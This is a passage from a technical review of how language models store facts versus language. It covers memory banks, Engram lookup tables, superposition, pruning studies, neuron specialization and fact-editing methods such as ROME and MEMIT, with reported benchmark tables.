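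In the paper's most striking result, fetched memories raised the 1.4-billion-parameter network's accuracy on the atomic numbers of chemical elements from 17% to 83% for the elements that appear least often in the training text. But all 118 atomic numbers take fewer than 850 bits, which would fit in about 425 parameters. The ordinary network may have used that capacity for something more useful, or training on other text may have overwritten the facts. Pouransari and colleagues favour the second explanation, because training changes a memory block only when a document concerns a related subject.

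A network of this size can learn the atomic numbers without a memory bank. Llama 3.2, with about 1 billion parameters, scored 96.6% before the researchers added any memories. It had trained on a different mixture of text, so Apple's own network may lack these facts because of its training more than its size.

### Experts and lookup tables

Mixture-of-experts models also hold more parameters than they use at once, but they choose experts separately for each token. *Mixture of Parrots* (2024), by Jelassi and colleagues, reports that adding experts improves memorisation more than reasoning. According to a summary by Pouransari and colleagues, if the number of active parameters stays fixed, memorisation keeps improving with more experts while reasoning levels off.

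Experts can help with more than recalling facts. Cheng and colleagues trained the three models in the table below on the same 262 billion tokens. The ordinary model and the mixture of experts both use 3.8 billion parameters per token, but the mixture of experts has 6.5 times as many in total. It scored about 16 points higher on trivia and about 23 points higher on school mathematics, though one comparison can't show where either score would level off.

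| | Ordinary, 4.1 billion | Experts, 26.7 billion | Experts and Engram, 26.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the Pile | 2.091 | 1.960 | 1.950 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 33.0% | 48.8% | 50.7% |
| Obscure facts (PopQA) | 15.1% | 19.2% | 19.4% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 48.6% | 57.4% | 60.4% |
| Varied reasoning tasks (BBH) | 42.8% | 50.9% | 55.9% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 35.5% | 58.4% | 60.6% |
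| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 15.2% | 28.3% | 30.7% |

Engram lets a model look up short sequences of tokens in large tables of vectors. Suppose the model has just read "Princess of Wales" and each word is one token. Engram looks up the last two tokens, "of Wales", and the last three, "Princess of Wales", ignoring differences such as capital letters. Several hash functions turn each sequence into row numbers, and Engram joins the vectors in those rows into one. The rows depend only on the tokens, so the phrase always produces the same vector.

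The same words can mean different things, and unrelated sequences sometimes share a row. A gate therefore compares the table's vector with what the model has worked out from the context:

α = σ(h · k / √d)

Here *h* is the model's current vector for the token and *k* is a vector from the table. Both are normalised and have *d* entries. The function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The model adds the looked-up information to its own vector in proportion to α, so a poor match has little effect. It does this at the second and fifteenth of its 30 layers.

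The gate opens at the ends of names such as "Alexander the Great" and of stock phrases such as "By the way", so Engram stores some surface statistics as well as information about particular people and places. *Lngram* (2026), a related design, behaves similarly and gets most of its benefit from sequences of two or three tokens.

Cheng and colleagues made room for the table by removing 17 of the 72 experts that the model chooses among. The two large models match in total parameters, active parameters, training text and compute, so Engram's advantage can't come from extra storage. The loss on the Pile fell by only 0.01, or about 1% in perplexity if the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual. Scores rose by 1.9 points on trivia and 0.2 on obscure facts, but by 5 on varied reasoning tasks.

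This is the strongest evidence in these experiments that local patterns compete with something else, though they may compete for layers of processing more than for storage. Cheng and colleagues describe earlier research on how one ordinary model processed "Diana, Princess of Wales". The vector for "Wales" first represented the country, then a royal title, and only at the sixth layer Diana herself. A table can supply much of this information at an earlier layer. The fifth layer of the Engram model most resembled roughly the twelfth layer of the baseline, which suggests that Engram left more layers free for reasoning.

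Engram may also free up attention capacity. After further training on long texts, models were tested on finding several items hidden in a document. The Engram model found 97.0% of them, compared with 84.2% for the baseline. The researchers used a copy of the Engram model from earlier in training, when its loss matched the baseline's, so better general prediction doesn't explain the gap.

They also varied how much of the unused parameter budget went to the table. Loss was lowest with 20% to 25% in the table, and giving it about 60% worked as well as giving it nothing. The best split shows only where the next parameter is equally useful inside or outside the table. It doesn't measure the share of capacity that surface statistics occupy, because the table also holds information about names, and an ordinary model might store the same patterns in fewer or more parameters.

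With Engram switched off, the model kept 29% to 44% of its performance on factual tests but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the table is the model's main store of facts. That is possible, because the vector for "Marie Curie" could carry her attributes, much as the embeddings did in the networks of Ravfogel and colleagues. But the model may store many facts elsewhere and need the table to identify whom a question is about. Cheng and colleagues also warn that removing Engram may disrupt other processing, because the model never trained without it.

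DeepSeek has since used Engram in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, according to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), and *NGM* (2026) describes a similar table in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

### Whether facts crowd out reasoning

Some researchers worry about the opposite problem, that stored facts leave too little room for reasoning. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has proposed building a "cognitive core", which he defines as "a few billion param model that maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability" (quoted in the online post *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits*). Such a model could look up the facts it lacks.

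This is a conjecture, and the theory of marginal value gives it only limited support, because an efficient learner would drop rarely mentioned birthplaces before dropping a compact, widely useful reasoning procedure. Facts could displace reasoning if training fails to find the compact procedure, or if good reasoning depends on many specialised facts that are each rarely needed.

The blogger Sean Goedecke raises the second possibility. A model may be able to use a technique only because it remembers examples of it, so it would lose the technique if it lost the examples. He also points to interpretability research at Anthropic in which larger models had more abstract concepts than smaller ones, such as "animal" rather than only "dog". If reasoning needs such concepts, it may not fit in a small model, no matter how few facts the model stores.

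Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, tested the trade-off in very small networks that read one character at a time. One dataset contained 196 single-digit additions and subtractions, with the four problems that combine 5 and 7 held out. The other contained 50 sentences of the form "Capital of X is Y". The researchers trained four networks on each dataset separately and then on both together. The parameter counts below are for arithmetic alone and differ slightly in the other runs.

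| Parameters | Held-back problems, arithmetic only | Capitals, facts only | Held-back problems, both | Capitals, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,460 | 40 of 40 attempts | 8.2% | 0 of 40 | 2.0% |
| 5,260 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 | 87.6% |
| 19,940 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 10.6 million | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 | 100% |

Barron and White conclude that the capacity to memorise may suppress generalisation. The larger networks failed on the held-back problems even when they trained on arithmetic alone, so facts about capitals can't have been the cause. They also had spare capacity in those runs, and if a lack of capacity were the problem, they should have done better than the smallest network. Their failure fits the explanation that a network with enough capacity to memorise every answer can do well in training without learning the rule.

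Training on both datasets together harmed the two smallest networks. The second-smallest lost 1 to 3 points on arithmetic and about 12 on the capitals, and Barron and White think it lacked the capacity to memorise both datasets fully. The smallest network's overall scores fell from 100% to 31.2% on addition and 39.4% on subtraction, although it learned just 2% of the capitals. The facts harmed its arithmetic without taking up much storage, which looks more like interference than crowding out. Barron and White also lengthened the text the network read at once from 9 characters to 24, which may have made the arithmetic harder to learn.

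The 40 arithmetic attempts covered only four problems, and the reported scores come from the best of many evaluations during training. The smallest network hadn't learned arithmetic in general. On problems with numbers up to 19, excluding those with only single-digit numbers, it got no additions right and fewer than 5% of subtractions.

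## Where language and facts sit inside trained models

Language and facts can compete for a network's weights only if the same weights could serve either. If they are separate in a trained model, that separation could be the result of competition, because a neuron used only for grammar isn't available for facts. They can also share weights, because a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, although those features then interfere with each other to some extent.

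### Three features in two dimensions

A language model represents each token as a vector, which every layer updates. A feature is a property of the text, such as "the subject is plural" or "this is about Marie Curie", that the model represents as a direction in the space of these vectors. A vector of two numbers allows two directions at right angles, so two features can each have their own dimension. In superposition, a model represents more features than the vectors have dimensions by using directions that overlap.

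*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in very small networks that squeeze a list of features f into a shorter vector x and then try to recover the list:

x = Wf

f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, b is a list of adjustable constants, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero.

Suppose features A, B and C point in directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, each with length 1, and b is zero. The inner product of any two directions is −1/2. If only A is present, A reads as 1, its full strength, and B and C read as −1/2, which ReLU turns into zero, so the recovery is perfect. If A and B are both present, each reads as 1 − 1/2, or half its true strength. Errors therefore arise only when features coincide. If the features occur independently, at least two coincide about 0.03% of the time when each is present 1% of the time, and half the time when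 each is present half the time.

Rare features are therefore easier to pack together. With five common features and two dimensions, the toy network gave the two most important features a dimension each and ignored the rest. When the features were rarer, it kept four of them as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. When they were rarer still, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. According to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), features that never occur together, such as particular sequences of words, are especially well suited to superposition. Facts about different people probably occur together only rarely, since few sentences call for both Marie Curie's birthplace and Napoleon's. Core grammar is probably harder to pack, because features such as plural subjects and past tenses are common and often occur together.

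*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) defines a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension that the network gives it, which is a different quantity from capacity in bits. If wᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, then

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

The sum includes feature *i* itself, so a feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. Each feature in the example has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4), or 2/3. The table shows what happens as more features share the same two dimensions, with their directions spread evenly around the circle (or at right angles, when there are two).

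| Features | Sum of squared overlaps with the others | Capacity of each feature | Total capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.2 | 2 |

Researchers also call these overlaps interference, but they are different from one training update overwriting another. The features' total capacity can't exceed the number of dimensions, so once the dimensions are fully used, one feature can gain capacity only if others lose some. In the paper's toy model, many features got either a whole dimension or nothing, depending on how much they mattered to the loss. This is the same marginal-value ranking as before, applied to dimensions instead of bits.

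*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) uses superposition to explain why larger models have lower loss. In weak superposition, a network represents only the most frequent features and drops the others, so its loss depends on how common the dropped features are. In strong superposition, it represents all the features, but their directions overlap. With *m* dimensions, the average squared overlap is about 1/*m*, and the loss falls in proportion. With 4,096 dimensions, a typical overlap is about 1/64.

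The paper found that four families of open models fit the strong regime. A review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), reports a fitted exponent of 0.91, close to the predicted 1. It adds that the measurements treat each vocabulary token as a feature and cover only the part of the model that turns vectors into predictions, so they don't identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network.

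A network in weak superposition would drop a rare fact entirely, while one in strong superposition would keep a blurred version that it may confuse with other facts. The evidence for strong superposition concerns tokens, and facts may behave differently. Small models failed to learn Gu and colleagues' biographies at all below a threshold, which looks more like dropped features than blurred ones.

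### What fails when weights are missing

Pruning sets some of a trained model's weights to zero. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) pruned four models from the OPT and LLaMA families, with 13 to 33 billion parameters, without retraining them. They compared how pruning affected recall of facts and the ability to use information in the prompt. Some prompts contained the answer, while others contained a false answer that the model had to repeat in place of the true one. In the hardest tests, the model saw 32 labeled lists of four numbers and had to work out the rule and label a new list. The table shows the highest level of pruning at which average accuracy stayed within 5% of its original value.

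| Task | Weights removed |
|---|---|
| Trivia questions, no source text (TriviaQA) | 30% |
| Factual questions, no source text (WebQuestions) | 40% |
| Trivia questions with a source text | 50% |
| Search-engine questions with a source text | 60% |
| Questions with a false answer in the text | 70% |
| Learning a rule from examples | 60–70% |

Separately trained models of different sizes showed the same pattern. In the OPT family, accuracy on questions without a source text was more than 5% lower with 13 billion parameters than with 30 billion, but with a source text, even 6.7 billion parameters were enough to avoid such a drop. Jin and colleagues conjecture that the number of parameters needed to store facts grows in proportion to the number of facts, while learning from a prompt may rely on a small set of weights that serves many tasks.

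They did not test grammar, so the results compare two uses of information rather than facts and language. The results also offer a hint about the limit claim, because if facts had filled the weights, removing 30% of the weights should have reduced recall by far more than 5%. However, the pruning method adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the missing ones, and trivia questions favour well-known facts. One of the four models, OPT-30B, had also trained on fewer than six tokens per parameter, so it may never have been close to full.

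In *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following*, Martra (2025) removed whole neurons from the feed-forward layers of two Llama 3.2 models. He scored each neuron by the difference between its largest and smallest incoming weights and removed those with the lowest scores.

| Test | 1 billion parameters, intact | 40% of neurons removed | 3 billion parameters, intact | 10% of neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
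| Exam questions (MMLU) | 31.1% | 26.9% | 56.1% | 43.3% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 6.6% | 2.1% | 26.8% | 14.2% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 10.4% | 15.2% | 9.4% | 13.1% |
| Multi-step reasoning (MuSR) | 34.0% | 42.9% | 36.4% | 37.3% |

Fluency fell along with knowledge, even as instruction-following rose. Removing 10% of the smaller model's neurons raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text by 54% and its perplexity on the last words of passages by 230%. The models had no instruction training and initially followed only about a tenth of the instructions, so the gains in instruction-following started from a very low base. Scores on a test of truthfulness also improved, but Martra attributes this mainly to how the test scores uncertain models. The pattern also depends on the rule used to choose which neurons to remove, since three other rules made the smaller model collapse at 10%.

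### Sorting weights by how widely a model uses them

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) uses a more informative criterion, curvature, to choose what to remove. Curvature measures how sharply the loss bends as the weights move in a given direction. Each memorised passage has its own sharp directions, but these differ between passages, so they look nearly flat when curvature is averaged over a large sample of text. Directions the model uses for many texts stay curved in the average.

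Computing this exactly for billions of weights is impractical, so the researchers approximated it one matrix at a time. Over about 20 million tokens, they recorded the vectors *a* that entered a matrix W and the gradients *g* at its output. From these they formed two averages, A = E[aaᵀ] and G = E[ggᵀ]. If A has eigenvectors vⱼ with eigenvalues μⱼ, and G has eigenvectors uᵢ with eigenvalues λᵢ, then

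W = Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

The curvature of each component is about λᵢμⱼ. It is high when ordinary text often activates the component's input direction and the loss is sensitive to its output direction. In three of the 32 layers of OLMo 2 7B, the researchers kept just enough of the highest-curvature components to account for 60% of the total curvature and set the rest to zero.

| Task | Share of original performance that remained |
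|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text | 93–99% |
| Factual questions without one | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

Perplexity on general text rose from 19.0 to 22.8, an increase of about 0.26 bits of loss per token, so ordinary prediction also got worse. The edited model still wrote varied text.

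The results separate widely used abilities from narrowly used ones, rather than language from facts. Arithmetic suffered more than factual recall. In one example, the edited model produced the same reasoning as before for a problem about sheep, but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy barely changed on common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% on the chief executives of companies. The method should produce roughly this pattern, because a component that few texts use has a low average curvature almost by definition.

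Rare facts and memorised passages both depended on the low-curvature part of the matrices. Memorised passages are part of the surface statistics of a text collection, so if language displaces facts, this is a likely place for it to happen. But Merullo and colleagues didn't show that passages and facts use the same components within that part, or test whether a model could learn more facts after losing the passages.

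All these experiments damage a finished model, and the order in which its abilities fail doesn't show what competed during training. In the invented learner from the theory, grammar displaced only 100 of 200,000 facts. If its store is cut by 30% and it keeps whatever is worth most per bit, all the grammar survives but 60,000 facts disappear. Facts would also fail first in a network where grammar had displaced none. Pruning shows that facts are fragile, because each one depends on information that nothing else in the network can replace. To show displacement, an experimenter would have to remove components that serve only language, train the damaged network on new facts, and find that it stored more of them than an intact network did.

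### Separate neurons for language

Most accounts of where facts sit start from the feed-forward layers. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) traces the idea to a 2021 paper by Geva and colleagues, which proposed that these layers work like a memory of keys and values. In simplified form, the output of a layer is

M = Σⱼ mⱼvⱼ, where mⱼ = f(kⱼ · x)

Here x is the model's current vector for a token. Each key kⱼ responds to some pattern in x, and the layer adds the matching value vⱼ in proportion to the response. One key might respond to a mention of Marie Curie, and its value might make "Warsaw" more likely. In 2022, Dai and colleagues claimed that a small group of "knowledge neurons", usually in the top layers, stores a fact such as Canada's capital. Researchers can test such claims by editing facts into chosen weights.

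Jin and colleagues found some support for this in a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Pruning 60% of the feed-forward weights reduced trivia accuracy by 14% more than pruning 60% of the attention weights did. A feed-forward layer in that model has about twice as many weights as an attention layer, which may explain part of the difference. But the two kinds of pruning harmed the model's ability to learn a rule from examples about equally, so facts do seem to depend more on the feed-forward layers.

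Grammar also depends on the feed-forward layers. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) identified 5,228 neurons in a Llama 3 model, 1.1% of those in its feed-forward layers, that seemed to matter for parts of speech. Disabling them changed the grammatical category of the next word in 41.2% of cases, compared with about 3.6% for the same number of random neurons.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such neurons serve only language. The researchers used six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters and 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of problems with a small difference that changed the answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each task, the researchers estimated how much every feed-forward neuron contributed to the answer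 and selected the top 0.1%. These sets overlapped by 12.9% on average for tasks of the same type and by 3.0% for tasks of different types.

They then replaced the activity of one task's top neurons with the activity from the alternative problem, and tested the models on other tasks. Disrupting the neurons for a language task lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4%, but on reasoning tasks by less than 0.5%. The models made grammatical errors but mostly reasoned as well as before. When the neurons for physical reasoning were disrupted, the models wrote well-formed sentences with wrong conclusions.

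This is strong evidence that large models rely on different neurons for grammar and for reasoning. But none of the 46 tasks belonged to a category for factual recall. Han and colleagues also selected the same small percentage of neurons for every task, so their results don't measure the share of a network that language takes up.

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* covers ten tasks, including a factual one, naming a country's capital. For each task in each of five models, the researchers looked for a circuit, the smallest set of connections between the model's components that preserves at least 85% of its performance. Circuits for subject–verb agreement used only 0.71% of the connections on average. The overlap between two circuits is the number of connections they share, divided by the number that either uses. The median overlap was 0.11 between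 a grammar-type task and a functional one such as recall or reasoning, and only slightly higher, 0.15, between two grammar-type tasks. By this measure, language doesn't have a region of its own. But circuits for grammar-type tasks worked better on each other's tasks than on functional ones, so grammar-type tasks may share some mechanisms.

Agreement alone looks more unified. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the units whose activity differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and found that various kinds of agreement relied on the same ones. This overlap fits the other evidence that core grammar is compact.

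Results of this kind depend heavily on method. An earlier study by AlKhamissi and colleagues located "language" units by comparing a model's activity on sentences and on lists of non-words, and found that setting those units to zero harmed the model. According to the circuit study, that comparison may have picked out a few outlier neurons, with values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. Even quantizing such neurons can severely damage a model. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for units specific to English or Chinese in 17 models. In 12 of them, disabling the English units did not harm English significantly more than Chinese, and the contrast between the two languages reversed under a different measure of importance.

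### Stronger models share less between facts

Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models*, measured how far different facts share the same weights. They wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each of 525 people, events and other subjects from Wikipedia. For each subject, they found the feed-forward value vectors that responded most distinctively to its questions, switched them off, and tested the model again:

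specialization = |score on other subjects − score on this subject| / original score

Both scores in the numerator come from the damaged model. If facts share vectors widely, switching some vectors off harms all subjects about equally, and the result is close to zero.

Across 20 open models, specialization correlated closely with accuracy on the questions (r = 0.92). In the Qwen1.5 family, specialization rose from 0.019 at half a billion parameters to 0.184 at 14 billion, while accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. Part of this correlation is built into the measure, because a model that only guesses has no knowledge to lose. But with guessing at 25%, the highest expected specialization score rises only from about 0.59 to 0.70 between those two models, so this effect can't explain the nearly tenfold increase.

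Specialization was also higher for popular subjects, and it appeared late in training. In OLMo 2, it stayed close to zero for the first 210,000 steps and below 0.1 until step 510,000, after accuracy had already begun to improve. Switching off 5% to 10% of the vectors for one subject sometimes raised scores on unrelated subjects above those of the intact model, which suggests that overlapping facts interfere with each other.

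Less sharing in larger models fits the idea that small models are short of room. But the measure compares facts with other facts, and Hong and colleagues left the first five layers intact because disabling them could ruin basic text processing. The measure therefore doesn't show how much room facts share with language.

They also tested whether it matters where a model stores new information by training two models with about 7 billion parameters on web pages about ten well-known subjects. Updating only a small set of feed-forward vectors, those that already responded most to the subjects, raised Llama 2's accuracy from 60% to 67%. Updating all the feed-forward vectors raised it to 63%, and updating an equally small random set lowered it to 58%. The same ranking held for Qwen2. The result is tentative because the test covered only ten subjects and the margins of error were larger than these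 differences, but it suggests that a model's recall depends partly on how training arranges facts in the weights, not only on the number of weights.

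## Model editing: what happens when facts are written into the weights

Model editing adds information to a trained model, whereas pruning removes it. Editing changes chosen weights so that the model gives a new answer to a factual question without retraining. This allows a reverse test of crowding out. If facts and language share capacity that is already full, adding new facts should make the model's language worse. Sequential editing, which changes many facts one after another, does often ruin a model's language, but it can do so after so few facts that a lack of capacity is an unlikely cause.

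### How ROME writes a fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. They first looked for the layers that recall facts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the subject's name so that the model could no longer answer correctly. Then they restored one internal state at a time to see which ones brought "Seattle" back. The feed-forward layers in the middle of the network mattered most when the model processed the last token of the name.

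ROME treats one matrix in such a layer, W, as a linear associative memory, which stores a key *k* and a value *v* as a pair if W*k* is close to *v*. The key represents a subject, such as Pierre Curie, and the value is what the layer adds to the model's computation when the model processes his name. An edit takes three steps.

1. ROME finds the key *k*\* by running the model on short random texts that end with the subject's name. It averages the vectors that enter W at the last token of the name.
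2. It finds the new value *v*\* by gradient descent. The search looks for a vector that makes the model predict the new answer, such as "medicine" after "Pierre Curie's area of work is". It also tries to keep the model's predictions after "Pierre Curie is a" as they were.
3. It changes the matrix to

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Meng and colleagues estimated C, the sum of kkᵀ over the old keys, from Wikipedia text. Of all the matrices that map *k*\* exactly to *v*\*, Ŵ has the smallest total squared error on the old pairs. The change is a single column multiplied by a single row, called a rank-one matrix.

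### Writing many facts at once

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the idea to thousands of facts. Their editor, MEMIT, collects the new keys in a matrix K₁ and the gaps between the desired and current values in a matrix R. It then adds to W the matrix

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

C₀ represents the old keys and includes a weight that sets how strongly the edit protects them. ROME stores each new value exactly. MEMIT instead minimises the total error over old and new pairs, so it can leave a small error in a new fact to avoid larger errors elsewhere.

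MEMIT also spreads each fact over several layers, which keeps the change to each layer small. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, it edits layers 3 to 8. It calculates the change in layer 8's output that the new facts require, then alters layer 3 to supply a sixth of it. Next, it measures the remaining gap, alters layer 4 to supply a fifth of that, and continues until layer 8 supplies whatever is left.

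### Scoring fluency after an edit

Meng and colleagues scored fluency by how varied the edited model's text is. They counted sequences of two and three words and calculated

−Σ f(k) log₂ f(k)

where f(k) is the frequency of sequence *k*. The final score is a weighted average for the two lengths, apparently in hundredths of a bit. A text that repeats "medicine" forever contains only one two-word sequence and scores zero. GPT-2 XL scored 626.6 before editing and 621.9 after a single ROME edit.

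This score detects repetition but not nonsense. Fifteen volunteers found text from ROME somewhat less fluent than text from a model edited by constrained fine-tuning, although the two methods had almost identical scores.

*The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used perplexity on ordinary sentences instead. The researchers edited GPT-2 XL to attribute a product called Motion to Microsoft instead of Apple. The variety score was still 612, but perplexity rose from 68 to 6,275. Accuracy on PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 70.8% to 54.6%, close to guessing. The damaged model still had a perfect score for locality, a standard check that an edit leaves unrelated answers unchanged.

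General benchmarks can also reveal damage. LAMBADA, where a model predicts the last word of a passage, and CoLA, where it judges whether a sentence is acceptable English, test language fairly directly. Many others test a mix of language, knowledge and reasoning.

### Gradual loss, then collapse

In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J one fact at a time, using CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements that Meng and colleagues wrote to replace true ones. With ROME, almost every new edit succeeded at first, but the model slowly forgot earlier edits, changed its answers about related subjects and did worse on four language tasks. Then, between 100 and 1,000 edits, it abruptly lost nearly everything, including the ability to accept new edits. With MEMIT, GPT-J reached this point after about 1,400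 edits.

Gupta and colleagues found that some of the edits that triggered the collapse with ROME also ruined a fresh model when made first. On average, these edits moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as ordinary edits did. MEMIT's collapses, however, depended on earlier edits, since the triggering fact did not ruin the model when it was edited first.

Yang and colleagues systematically searched for single edits that make a model collapse. Of the CounterFact edits they tried with ROME, 77 collapsed GPT-2 XL, 85 collapsed GPT-J, and 21 collapsed the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The worst edit to GPT-J raised its perplexity from 50 to about 184,000. A model that gave every token the same probability would score about 50,000. In the two GPT models, most of the destructive edits concerned a subject whose name was a single common word at the start of the prompt, as in "Minecraft, created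 by".

Yang and colleagues then made 107 edits in a row to Llama 2, using either these hard cases or ordinary ones.

| Edits to Llama 2 | Perplexity | PIQA | Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | Factual questions (Natural Questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 37.3 | 78.5% | 68.1% | 18.6% |
| 107 ordinary, ROME | 37.5 | 78.0% | 67.3% | 17.3% |
| 107 ordinary, MEMIT | 99.8 | 70.7% | 49.2% | 1.2% |
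| 107 hard, ROME | 119 billion | 54.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 107 hard, MEMIT | 68,500 | 52.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Nearly every combination of editing method and model collapsed within 60 hard edits. MEMIT on GPT-2 XL was one of the exceptions, mainly because only 23 of the 107 edits succeeded.

The row for MEMIT's ordinary edits is the most relevant to crowding out, because it shows that adding new facts damaged old facts more than it damaged the model's language ability. The model kept almost three-quarters of its accuracy on LAMBADA but lost nearly all its ability to answer factual questions.

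*Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports harm from four editing methods, including ROME and MEMIT, in tests on GPT-2 XL and two 7-billion-parameter Llama models. It recommends regularization, which limits how far an edit can change the weights.

### Too few facts to fill a matrix

CounterFact contains 749 different answers, so specifying the answer for an edit takes at most about 10 bits. The matrix that ROME edits in GPT-J has 67 million weights (4,096 × 16,384). At 2 bits per weight, it could hold about 134 million bits, and the six matrices that MEMIT edits could hold about 805 million.

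| Edits to GPT-J | Number of edits | Information added | Share of the edited matrices' capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, a destructive edit | 1 | 10 bits | less than 0.00001% |
| ROME, one at a time, at collapse | 100 to 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 bits | 0.0007% to 0.007% |
| MEMIT, one at a time, at collapse | about 1,400 | 14,000 bits | 0.002% |
| MEMIT, one batch, no collapse | 10,000 | 100,000 bits | 0.01% |

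Counting the bits needed to pick out the right subject would roughly double or triple these amounts, which would still be tiny.

The matrices already held information and may have been full. But if they were full and stored information efficiently, they would lose only about as much as they gained. A thousand new facts might displace a thousand old ones, or 10,000 bits of surface statistics, but they wouldn't wipe out the model's entire command of English. CounterFact edits also replace existing facts, so in principle they need little extra room.

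A better test adds facts the model lacks, as Meng and colleagues did with 10,000 real facts from the zsRE dataset. The table combines those results with fluency scores from a separate run of 10,000 CounterFact edits. "Consistency" measures how closely the model's text about a subject resembles a reference text.

| Edits to GPT-J | New facts recalled | Unrelated facts correct | Fluency | Consistency |
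|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 26.4% | 27.0% | 622.4 | 29.4 |
| MEMIT, one batch | 96.7% | 26.6% | 619.9 | 40.1 |
| ROME, one at a time | 21.0% | 0.9% | 589.6 | 3.3 |
| fine-tuning | 69.6% | 24.1% | 293.9 | 15.9 |

MEMIT added about 7,000 facts that the model had not been able to recall, and the model's accuracy on unrelated facts hardly changed. This model, at least, had room for them. But in the CounterFact run, the edits lowered the model's success rate on closely related subjects from 83.5% to 73.7%.

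The earlier table shows that MEMIT did less harm when it wrote 10,000 facts in one batch than when it wrote about 1,400 one at a time, with the same model, dataset and formula. If the harm came from a lack of storage capacity, it would not depend on whether the facts were written together. The variety score can miss a collapse, but the high consistency score and the accuracy on unrelated facts make one unlikely.

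The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) gives some support to the full-store explanation. It reports that a revised editor, r-ROME, fixed the sudden collapses but not the slow decline on language tasks, and concludes that a model's editing capacity has an upper limit. That may well be true, but the limit is not necessarily one of bits. An exact edit fixes the output for one direction among the possible keys, and GPT-J's matrix has only 16,384 independent directions, so an editor of this kind could run out of directions while using a tiny fraction of the matrix's capacity in bits.

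### Overlapping keys

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, calculated what a series of ROME-style edits does to an old fact. If the old fact has key *k*ⱼ, then after *n* edits its value has changed by

Σᵢ p(kᵢ, kⱼ)·δᵢ, where p(kᵢ, kⱼ) = (C⁻¹kᵢ)ᵀkⱼ / ((C⁻¹kᵢ)ᵀkᵢ)

Here δᵢ is the change that edit *i* makes to its own value, and *p* is the share of that change that carries over to the old fact. If the two keys are at right angles after a rescaling that makes all directions equally common, *p* is zero and the edit does not change the old fact. The same formula describes how later edits disturb earlier ones.

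Hu and colleagues compared 128 subjects in 11 models, including some from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families, to see how much real keys overlap. Most overlaps were close to zero, but every layer of every model had some large ones. For the Russian writers Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky, the overlap *p* was 1.00 in the first layer of GPT-J. Editing that layer to change Mayakovsky's native language to French would therefore change Bukovsky's to French too. Within each family, larger models tended to have less overlap, which Hu and colleagues attribute to their greater capacity.

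They conclude that overlap is the fundamental reason sequential editing fails. Overlap explains gradual loss well, because each edit slightly disturbs many old facts. It also connects the damage to limited capacity, since more keys must overlap in a space with fewer dimensions.

However, overlap alone doesn't explain sudden collapse. Hu and colleagues argue that the leakage grows in proportion to the number of edits, but the overlaps they measured average about zero, so many leaks should cancel. Suppose 1,000 equally large edits each leak 1% of their size into the same old fact. The leaks add up to ten times the size of one edit if they all push in the same direction, but only about a third of one edit if their directions are random. Ordinary overlap also doesn't explain why a single edit can ruin a model, unless the edit is enormous.

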